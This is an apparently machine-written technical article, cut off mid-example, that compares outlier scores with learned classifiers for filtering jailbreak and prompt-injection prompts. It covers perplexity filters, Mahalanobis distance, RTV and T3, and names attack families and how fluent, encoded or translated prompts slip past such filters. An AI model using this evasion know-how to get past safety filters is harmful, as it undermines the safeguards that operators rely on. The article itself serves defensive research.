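# Detecting harmful or out-of-distribution inputs to foundation models: outlier scores compared with learned classifiers

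## What the two kinds of detector measure

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusals. Many operators therefore add a filter, a separate and usually much smaller program that reads each prompt first and decides whether the model should answer it.

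An *outlier score* measures how much a new prompt differs from a set of safe prompts, and can be built without examples of harmful ones. A *learned classifier* is trained on labelled benign and malicious prompts, and estimates how likely a new prompt is to be malicious.

Computer security made a similar distinction earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) describes two strategies for detecting break-ins. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. It can catch new kinds of attack, but an attacker may be able to gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Signature detection looks for behaviour on a prepared list of undesirable behaviour. It is good at catching known attacks but poor at catching new ones, and someone has to keep the list up to date. A learned classifier resembles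 signature detection, except that it generalises from its examples, whereas a signature has to match.

Both kinds of filter have the same outer form, a score plus a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the score as s(x; R), where x is the prompt and R is the reference set, meaning the examples that go into building the score. For an outlier score these are safe prompts. For a classifier they are labelled prompts of both kinds. A separate calibration set C of benign prompts then fixes the threshold τ:

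τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) for x in C

The filter flags every prompt that scores above the threshold τ. The operator is willing to flag a share α of benign prompts by mistake. With α = 5% and 200 calibration prompts, τ is set so that about 10 of them score above it. Replacing C changes τ but not the scores, while replacing R can change both.

### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

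A prompt is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference data. Prompts can be OOD, harmful, both, or neither.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Both methods usually pass it. | "Write a friendly email from a bank asking the customer to confirm their password." An outlier score tends to miss it. A classifier catches it if the training data cover phishing. |
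| **Atypical** | A question in Zulu about a COBOL error, with forty lines of log file pasted in. An outlier score tends to flag it by mistake. A classifier usually passes it. | A request for malware, encoded in Base64 and followed by a string of random symbols. An outlier score tends to catch it. A classifier may miss it if the technique is new. |

An outlier score misses harmful inputs that are typical and flags benign inputs that are atypical, however well its builder estimates what is typical. A classifier's mistakes are harder to predict because they depend on its training examples. It can even flag inputs that are both typical and benign. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It lists the words that weigh most heavily towards "injection" in a simple word-based classifier, including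 "tool", "disregard", "system" and "hidden". An ordinary question about how to make a backup tool disregard hidden system files contains all four, so such a classifier could wrongly flag it.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) disputes the importance of the typical-harmful cell. It argues that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution, since they have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a suffix of random symbols, but much less so for persuasive paraphrase or for a harmful request in plain English with no trick in it, like the phishing email in the table. The paper's formal set-up also combines harmfulness with atypicality, because the distribution it labels harmful includes adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries. That is reasonable for an operator who wants to block all three, but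 one who wants to block only dangerous requests would get a false alarm for every harmless off-topic question.

### The best possible test

Suppose that benign prompts have probability density p_benign(x) and harmful prompts have density p_harmful(x). In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at any permitted false-positive rate, the test with the highest detection rate is the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio:

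p_harmful(x) / p_benign(x)

Suppose a detector has a limit on false positives. Flagging a region of prompts adds false positives in proportion to the benign prompts there, and detections in proportion to the harmful ones. The ratio of harmful to benign prompts is therefore the number of detections gained per false positive, so the detector catches the most harmful prompts by flagging the regions with the highest ratios first until it reaches the limit.

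An outlier score cannot use the numerator. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that flagging prompts where the benign density is low amounts to thresholding 1 / p_benign(x). The following invented figures, for four regions of equal size, show how this can fail.

| Region | p_benign | p_harmful | Ratio | 1 / p_benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
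| Requests to draft an email | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5 | 11 |
| Questions about rare programming languages | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 12.5 |
| Encoded or garbled text | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose the operator will tolerate a false-positive rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio ranks garbled text first and email requests second. Flagging both catches 85% of harmful prompts and reaches the 10% limit. The outlier score also ranks garbled text first, but ranks rare programming languages second. Flagging those two regions catches 45% of harmful prompts and misflags 9% of benign ones, so also flagging the email requests would exceed the limit.

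If the harmful prompts were spread evenly, with 0.25 in each region, the ratio would be 0.25 / p_benign and the last two columns would rank the regions identically. Blanchard and colleagues state this as the general condition: the outlier rule is optimal if the harmful density is constant over the *support* of the benign distribution, that is, the region where safe prompts occur. Where harmful prompts are far from evenly spread and still overlap heavily with benign ones, the rule can do "arbitrarily poorly". (Outside the support p_benign is zero, both quantities are infinite, and the two tests agree.)

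Common outlier methods make an implicit assumption about how outliers are distributed. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) show that finding low-density points is equivalent to separating real data from samples of a chosen background distribution. They note that Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take this background to be uniform. Such an outlier score is in effect a classifier trained against an attacker whose prompts are spread uniformly over the whole space.

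Which space, though? Text filters often work on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that an encoder model produces for each text, or on *activations*, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it reads the prompt. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the choice matters even with unlimited data. If an invertible function f re-maps the space, the density of each point changes:

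new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Points that f pushes apart become less dense, and points that it squeezes together become denser. Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that makes a distribution perfectly uniform, so that no point stands out any more, and another that imposes whatever ranking one likes. Nothing about the prompts has changed in either case. In the likelihood ratio the same factor divides both densities and cancels, which is why an ideal classifier does not care about the coordinates. Real classifiers, with limited data, still benefit from a good representation. But for an outlier score the choice of encoder is itself a guess about where attacks will fall, and a better density estimate does not remove it.

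A classifier gets at the ratio through its labels. If c(x) is the probability of "malicious" that a well-trained classifier gives to prompt x, Bayes' rule yields

p_harmful(x) / p_benign(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (benign share / malicious share)

with the shares taken from the training data. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking the work of AI agents, uses this identity with plain logistic regression and reports that a few hundred examples were enough to control false alarms in its experiments. The classifier need not even get the ratio itself right. As *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proves, any score that always rises or always falls with the ratio gives an equivalent test.

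An intermediate approach, from Blanchard and colleagues, trains a classifier to separate known safe data from an unlabelled mixture, so it needs no labelled attacks. For a prompt filter, the mixture would be a log of live traffic. If a share π of the mixture is harmful, the likelihood ratio between the mixture and the safe data is (1 − π) + π × p_harmful(x) / p_benign(x), which ranks prompts exactly as the true likelihood ratio does. However, their bound on the excess error grows with 1/π, so if one prompt in a thousand is malicious, small errors in separating safe data from the mixture can become a thousand times larger in separating benign prompts from harmful ones.

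### What each approach assumes about future attacks

An operator who uses an outlier score assumes that future attacks will fall where ordinary traffic is sparse, and that ordinary traffic will continue to resemble the reference set. The score can detect an attack that uses any technique, including one not yet invented, as long as the input is unusual in the chosen representation. An attacker can evade detection by phrasing the request as an everyday one. Blanchard and colleagues write that a single novelty in a region of high nominal density "will appear nominal".

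A classifier relies on future attacks resembling the malicious examples it was trained on. Where training prompts of either kind are scarce, the data hardly constrain the estimated ratio, so the classifier is extrapolating. This is Ganguly and colleagues' main objection to classifiers. They argue that attackers need only find a prompt structure outside the training distribution, while defenders must keep extending their catalogues. Older evidence supports this concern. Axelsson reports that in a large test of signature-based intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates "fell sharply" on previously unknown attacks. How far a modern classifier generalises from one *attack family* (a group of malicious prompts made by the same technique) to another has to be measured, because the theory does not settle it.

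### Error rates on a small example

In a hypothetical example, a filter gives ten benign prompts the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, and five malicious prompts the scores 0.31, 0.62, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94. It flags every prompt that scores above 0.50.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign prompts that the filter flags | 2 of 10, or 20% |
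| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate, TPR) | Share of malicious prompts that the filter flags | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that are malicious | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one | 46 of 50 pairs, or 0.92 |
| FPR@95 | FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of malicious prompts | 3 of 10, or 30% |

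AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For FPR@95, catching 95% of only five prompts means catching all five. The threshold therefore has to drop below 0.31, and three benign prompts then score above it.

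A filter can have a good AUROC and still be useless in practice. If the benign prompt that scored 0.70 had scored 0.97 instead, AUROC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.86, but an operator who allowed no false positives would catch none of the five attacks instead of three. Tehabsim and colleagues object to AUROC because it averages over the full range of false-positive rates, including rates that no operator would accept. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise distinguishes ranking quality, which AUROC measures, from the quality of allow-or-block decisions under a limit on false positives.

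FPR@95 sets the threshold by fixing the detection rate at 95%, then measures the resulting false-positive rate. An operator with a limit on false positives needs the detection rate at a fixed FPR of, say, 1%. A detector that does well on one of these measures can do badly on the other.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two unrelated things. *Probability calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Among prompts to which a classifier gives an 80% chance of being malicious, 80% should be malicious. Expected calibration error is the usual summary of the mismatch. "Calibration" can also mean choosing a threshold on a calibration set, which requires only the ranking of scores. Outlier scores, which are mostly distances or densities, can therefore have a calibrated threshold without being probabilities.

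A classifier's score can be far off as a probability and still rank prompts just as well. Suppose a classifier is trained on data that are half malicious, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on that mixture. A prompt that scores 0.9 then has odds of 9 to 1 of being malicious. In live traffic with one malicious prompt per 999 benign ones, the same prompt has odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, so the score is too high by a factor of about 100. The ranking of prompts does not change, and neither does a threshold set using benign scores alone.

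A threshold that gives an α of 1% on one set of benign prompts may give a different α on another. Even the formal guarantees of conformal methods hold only if the calibration prompts and new prompts are interchangeable. The threshold also has to come from data other than the test set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, picks its 1% threshold on the same benign prompts it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a real deployment would have to pick the threshold in advance.

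### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

FPR is the share of benign prompts flagged and detection rate is the share of malicious prompts flagged, so neither depends on how common attacks are, but precision depends heavily on it. Suppose we compare two filters on a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of them malicious.

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
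| 90% detection at 5% FPR | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 60% detection at 0.1% FPR | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |

The first filter catches 300 more attacks and raises fifty times as many false alarms. If a flag means a refusal, nearly 50,000 people with a legitimate question have been turned away. If it means a cheap second check, the first filter may still be the better buy. A single formula covers both rows:

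odds that a flagged prompt is malicious = (malicious ÷ benign prompts) × (detection rate ÷ FPR)

The last factor is 18 for the first filter and 600 for the second. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by this factor gives about 1 to 56 for the first filter and 3 to 5 for the second, so only the second comes close to even odds.

This argument comes from Axelsson, whose example is a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%. Lowering the detection rate to 70% matters much less, reducing precision from 66% to 58% at the lower FPR. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, and that staff who see too many false alarms will soon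 ignore all alarms.

Recent detectors show the same fall in precision as attacks become rarer. For one fine-tuned prompt-injection classifier, *PIDS-Bench* gives a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten is an injection, 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. In all three cases, the classifier is about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. Several detectors in that study flag difficult benign cases more often than easy ones, so a precision figure means little unless one knows which benign cases were included.

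Low base rates are a bigger problem for outlier scores than for learned classifiers if ordinary users often write unusual things, because each of those prompts may cause a false alarm. Axelsson found something similar in the few results available for intrusion detectors in 2000. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the example allowed, while some signature-based detectors came close to the target. Axelsson wrote that it was still an open question whether any system could catch novel intrusions without anomaly detection.

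## Perplexity filters and distance from normal activations

Perplexity is the simplest outlier score for text. A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens that actually came next were:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

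where t is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short prompt the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The prompt is as hard to predict as one in which every token is a random pick from four equally likely options. If the last token were a misprint with a probability of 1 in 5,000, perplexity would rise from 4 to 20.

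Perplexity responds to wording much more than to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexities of three short sentences under GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short garbled passage. If 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the 10 garbled tokens after them have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 35, which would not stand out. *Windowed perplexity* avoids this by cutting the prompt into short runs of, say, 10 tokens and flagging the prompt if any run's perplexity exceeds the threshold. However, a long benign prompt contains many runs, and a single odd one is enough to flag it.

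### What perplexity filters catch

In 2023, two groups proposed perplexity filters in response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings it finds usually look like gibberish.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) computed GPT-2 perplexity for 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as regular text. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and they tended to contain code, mathematics, misspellings, irregular symbols or languages other than English.

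Short prompts score high partly because a model has little context for predicting their tokens. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) notes that later tokens in a sentence are easier to predict, and recommends comparing each sentence only with others of the same length. Alon and Kamfonas instead accounted for length by training a decision-tree classifier on the perplexity and number of tokens of each prompt, using labelled attacks. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, with far fewer false alarms than a plain threshold, but it caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. This in effect turned an outlier score into a small learned classifier, but neither feature could reveal a fluent attack.

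Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, computed perplexity with the protected model itself. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so the filter lets all of those requests through and relies on the model's own training to handle them. Across five small chat models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past the filter. The plain version flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions. The windowed version flagged an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many legitimate users untenable, and suggested that a high score should trigger further checks instead.

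They also tried an attack that lowered the prompt's perplexity while searching for a suffix. Nearly all of the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at that point the suffix worked hardly better than no suffix. This result was encouraging, but it depended on the weakness of the search programs available in 2023.

An attacker who starts from fluent text does not face this trade-off. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. A filter with 10-token windows, run at five thresholds, flagged none of 3,000 records. Those records are the same 100 prompts repeated across six models and five thresholds, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The paper also defines a "semantic" jailbreak as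 one with perplexity in the ordinary range, which partly determined the result. However, nobody had optimised these public prompts against a filter.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for prompt injections. With a perplexity filter in place, three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 65%, 98% and 99.8% of the time. When the attackers adapted to the filter, the rates were 75%, 68% and 62%, so adapting brought no consistent gain, perhaps because the filter was blocking so little. Most of the injections printed in the paper are readable instructions. One, from the attack with the 98% success rate, is a fluent paragraph that ends in a short run of unrelated words and digits, much like the diluted prompt in the example above.

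### Comparing two language models

Perplexity is calculated by dividing a text's log-likelihood by its length in tokens. The raw *likelihood*, which is the product of all the token probabilities, has no such correction and can fail badly as an outlier score. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested it with internet newsgroup posts as the familiar data and one-sentence film reviews as the out-of-distribution data. Likelihood under a Llama 2 model gave an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that nearly every film review received a higher likelihood than nearly every newsgroup post. The reviews were much shorter, and each additional token lowers a text's likelihood. A 10-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰, while a 200-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2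 has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, even though each of its tokens is easier to predict.

Their remedy is to compare two models, one pretrained on general text and one fine-tuned on the familiar data:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Length affects both models' scores similarly, so its effect largely cancels in the ratio. On the same newsgroup test, the ratio reached an AUROC of 1.000. The pretrained model stands in for the unknown distribution of outliers, so the method assumes that outliers will be ordinary human writing. This is more plausible than assuming they are spread evenly over all possible strings, but it can still be wrong.

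Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model only on legitimate messages and used the likelihood ratio between it and a second model to detect spam. On the Enron emails, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for likelihood alone. On text messages, likelihood alone did better, at 0.960 against 0.866, which they attribute to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters. Such text is improbable under both models, so the ratio is less informative. When they also fine-tuned the second model on labelled spam, the ratio's AUROC for text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. This made the method a learned classifier, because the numerator of the ratio now came from a model trained on labelled examples.

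The ratio is also unreliable for short questions, which matters for a prompt filter. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, it separated general yes/no questions from school maths problems with an AUROC of only 0.05. Scoring the model's answer instead raised this to 0.72, but the model then has to respond before the prompt can be filtered.

### Mahalanobis distance

A different kind of outlier score measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of normal prompts. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

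d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the list of features for the new prompt, μ is their mean over normal prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together.

Suppose a detector uses two features that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. In normal prompts they usually rise and fall together.

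| Prompt | Features | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

Prompt A's Euclidean distance from the mean is twice prompt B's, but both of A's features are high together, as they often are in normal prompts. B's values are ordinary individually but unusual together. Normal prompts have a variance of 1.9 along A's diagonal and only 0.1 along B's. Mahalanobis distance divides each prompt's Euclidean distance by the standard deviation along its diagonal, so A scores 2.83 / √1.9 ≈ 2.1 and B scores 1.41 / √0.1 ≈ 4.5. A filter with a threshold of 3 would flag B and pass A.

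If normal prompts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, points at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same density, so thresholding the distance is the low-density test from the previous section. Rotating or rescaling the features does not change the distances if the mean and covariance are recomputed afterwards. Recomputing them does not preserve the distances under a nonlinear change, such as a move to another layer or model.

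Estimating Σ also takes data. It has 120 separate entries for 15 features and about 8.4 million for the full activations at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the raw estimate has no inverse. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance with one example per class, while cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

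### What counts as far away

Liu and colleagues used the activations of LLaMA models at the last token of each text. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different datasets, such as film reviews and factual questions, Mahalanobis distance separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99. They also tested banking requests, treating half of the request types as familiar and half as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar requests, the 7-billion-parameter model missed 57% of the unfamiliar ones and the 65-billion-parameter model missed 26%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the familiar requests reduced its misses to 23%. The distance between two requests can therefore vary greatly from one model to another. Harmful requests are often like the unfamiliar banking requests, since they may share their topic, language and style with many benign ones.

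Even storing the 7-billion-parameter model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered its AUROC on the film-review test from 0.991 to 0.955. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested *SALLIE*, a learned detector that looks up a prompt's nearest labelled neighbours at several layers, on a model they had not used to choose its settings. The detector's F1 score on text, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 with the old threshold and 0.79 with one recalibrated for the new model. For another model, none of the settings they searched met their limit on false positives.

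### A detector with two kinds of normal prompt

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, choose a few features related to refusal so that they don't have to estimate millions of covariances. Their detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), builds on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in 13 chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. Derya and Sunar estimate this direction at a given layer by averaging the activations separately for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, then subtracting one average from the other.

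For each new prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the prompt's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. RTV does this for each of the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The paper calls the resulting 15 features a fingerprint.

The next step is unusual for a safety filter, because RTV treats both harmless and plainly harmful prompts as legitimate. It fits a separate mean and covariance to each group, with a standard correction (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage) that keeps the covariance estimate stable in small samples. The score is the distance to whichever group is nearer:

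M(x) = min( d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x) )

A plain request for bomb-making instructions should lie close to the harmful group, get a low score and reach the model. RTV provides no protection if the model then complies. It looks for prompts that resemble neither group, on the theory that a jailbreak has to disturb the model's usual refusal pattern. A single mean for all 200 prompts would have worked badly because it would fall between the two groups, where the jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar examined also lie.

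RTV therefore requires harmful examples but no jailbreaks. It is an outlier score with respect to jailbreaks, computed from features defined partly with labelled data.

The threshold T is the 95th percentile of the scores of the harmless and harmful calibration prompts combined. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 50 prompts from each of nine attack families, using the same calibration throughout. They compared it with JBShield, an earlier detector that learns from 30 examples of each family and assumes the defender knows which family to expect.

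| Attack family | How the prompt disguises the request | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Jailbreaks that people shared online | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | Machine-made suffix | 88% | 98% |
| SAA | Fixed template plus machine-made suffix | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text evolved by a genetic algorithm | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another language model | 58% | 77% |
| DrAttack | Request split into innocuous parts | 100% | 97% |
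| Puzzler | Indirect clues | 100% | 99% |
| Zulu | Translation into Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Base64 | Encoding as letters and digits | 100% | 97% |

A detector that scores 100% on 50 prompts could have a true detection rate as low as about 93%. The two columns may also measure slightly different things. JBShield's 77% cannot be a share of 50 prompts, because 77% of 50 is 38.5. If JBShield's figures are accuracies over equal numbers of jailbreaks and other prompts, it caught at least 94% of the AutoDAN prompts, clearly more than RTV, but possibly as few as 54% of the PAIR prompts.

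RTV does worst on AutoDAN and PAIR, whose prompts are readable. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones, and suggest combining RTV with an analysis of the prompt's meaning. Perplexity filters are also weak on readable prompts. RTV improves on them for jailbreaks shared online, catching 48 of 50, whereas the filters from Alon and Kamfonas and from Pratap and colleagues caught none of the human-written prompts in their own collections.

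The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 are harder to interpret because the study includes no separate test of harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64. Its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. RTV may be detecting the language or the encoding, in which case it would also flag an ordinary question in Zulu.

Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on 164 prompts from an attack of their own. It caught all of them at a 5% false-positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate. These results are somewhat flattering, because they designed RTV after studying the traces that this attack leaves in the activations. On the same prompts they varied the features and the amount of calibration data:

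| Set-up | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Layer 18 only | 97.6% |
| Layer 25 only | 68.9% |
| Layer 32 only | 95.1% |
| All three layers, last token only | 92.7% |
| All three layers, last five tokens | 100% |
| As above, with 20 calibration prompts per group | 100% |
| As above, with 10 calibration prompts per group | 79.3% |

Layer 25 is by far the weakest, although it lies between two good layers, so an operator can't assume that any middle layer will work well. The drop with 10 prompts per group occurs because ten examples are too few to estimate the covariance matrix for 15 features, and the threshold rose from about 5 to 11.

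False positives here include plainly harmful prompts that RTV flags. With the full calibration set, RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts and 3 of 100 harmful ones, which averages to the 5% target. The 7% rate is the one that matters to ordinary users. According to the paper's appendix, these figures use a threshold chosen on the test prompts themselves.

All these experiments used one model. An operator would have to choose the layers and fit the detector again for a different model. The paper also reports that attackers with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7% of prompts.

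## Trust The Typical: estimating where safe prompts lie

RTV describes normal prompts by two averages and the spread around each. Ordinary chatbot requests range from recipes to database errors, so two bell-shaped distributions may describe them poorly. *Support estimation* assumes less about the shape of the data. It tries to outline the whole region where safe prompts occur and flags whatever falls outside.

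Ganguly and colleagues built their detector, T3 (short for Trust The Typical), on this idea. It learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. On most of their benchmarks, it beat guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

### The typical-set argument

In a space with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unusual. Suppose each of an embedding's 1,024 numbers independently follows a standard bell curve. Density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But the squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so nearly every sample lies about √1,024 = 32 away, and 90% lie between 30.8 and 33.2. Information theorists call the region that holds nearly all the samples the *typical set*. Here it is a thin shell, and a test that flags only low-density points would pass a point at the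 centre, although samples almost never land there.

T3 extends the image detector introduced in *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). *Forte* gives an example of likelihood failing to identify outliers. A generative model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles tended to assign a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Using likelihood to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.065, compared with 0.998 for one version of Forte.

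Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca lie from their mean, and the distances closely matched the theoretical shell. This supports the claim that safe prompts are concentrated, but not the claim that harmful prompts lie elsewhere, because a shell in 1,024 dimensions has room for many kinds of text at the same distance from the mean. Ganguly and colleagues claim in the paper that adversarial prompts must be atypical, but in their conference poster they claim only that such prompts tend to be.

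The paper's tests of simpler outlier scores are evidence against the stronger claim. Measured by Mahalanobis distance from the safe prompts, harmful requests in plain English were usually more typical than safe prompts. The AUROC was 0.25 on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, which means that in three out of four pairs of one safe and one harmful prompt, the safe prompt was the more unusual one. The AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, a similar collection.

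The result also depends on how varied the safe prompts are. Mahalanobis distance detected toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944 when Alpaca was the only safe data, but its AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.73 on six toxicity benchmarks when the safe data was a mixture of datasets.

### The one-class support vector machine

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a standard tool for support estimation, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), in 2001. It maps each training example x to a point φ(x) in a new space, then looks for a plane that separates these points from the origin with the widest possible margin. *Fitted Learning* (2016) describes the origin as the only member of the second class. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) gives the optimisation problem:

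minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νl) × Σ tⱼ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xⱼ)⟩ ≥ ρ − tⱼ and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every example j

where l is the number of examples, w is the direction of the plane, ρ is its offset, and tⱼ is how far example j falls on the wrong side.

Nobody has to compute φ. The method needs only a *kernel*, a measure of similarity between two examples, which is usually

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel K equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score of a new example x is Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and the SVM flags x if the score is below ρ. A large γ makes similarity fall quickly with distance, so the boundary follows the training examples closely and may split into separate regions.

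The parameter ν limits the share of training examples that the SVM may leave outside the boundary. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νl). Every example outside the boundary gets this maximum weight, so there can be at most νl of them. With l = 1,000 training examples and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 1/50, and at most 50 examples can lie outside.

*Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) describes setting ν to 0.05 as one way to enclose about 95% of the data. But the strict limit applies only to the training examples, and new safe prompts may fall outside the boundary more often. An operator therefore still needs a calibration set to choose the threshold.

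### T3's nearest-neighbour features

T3 computes a few features that describe a prompt's surroundings and fits a one-class SVM to them, although a one-class SVM can also work directly on embeddings.

T3 passes each prompt through three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and rescales every embedding to length 1. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Together, the balls estimate the support of the distribution of safe prompts.

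Here is an invented example with one dimension instead of a thousand, six safe reference prompts (S) and k = 1:

```
Position      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18
Safe prompts     S  S     S  S                    S        S
Region        ===================        ============================
New prompts                B          X
```

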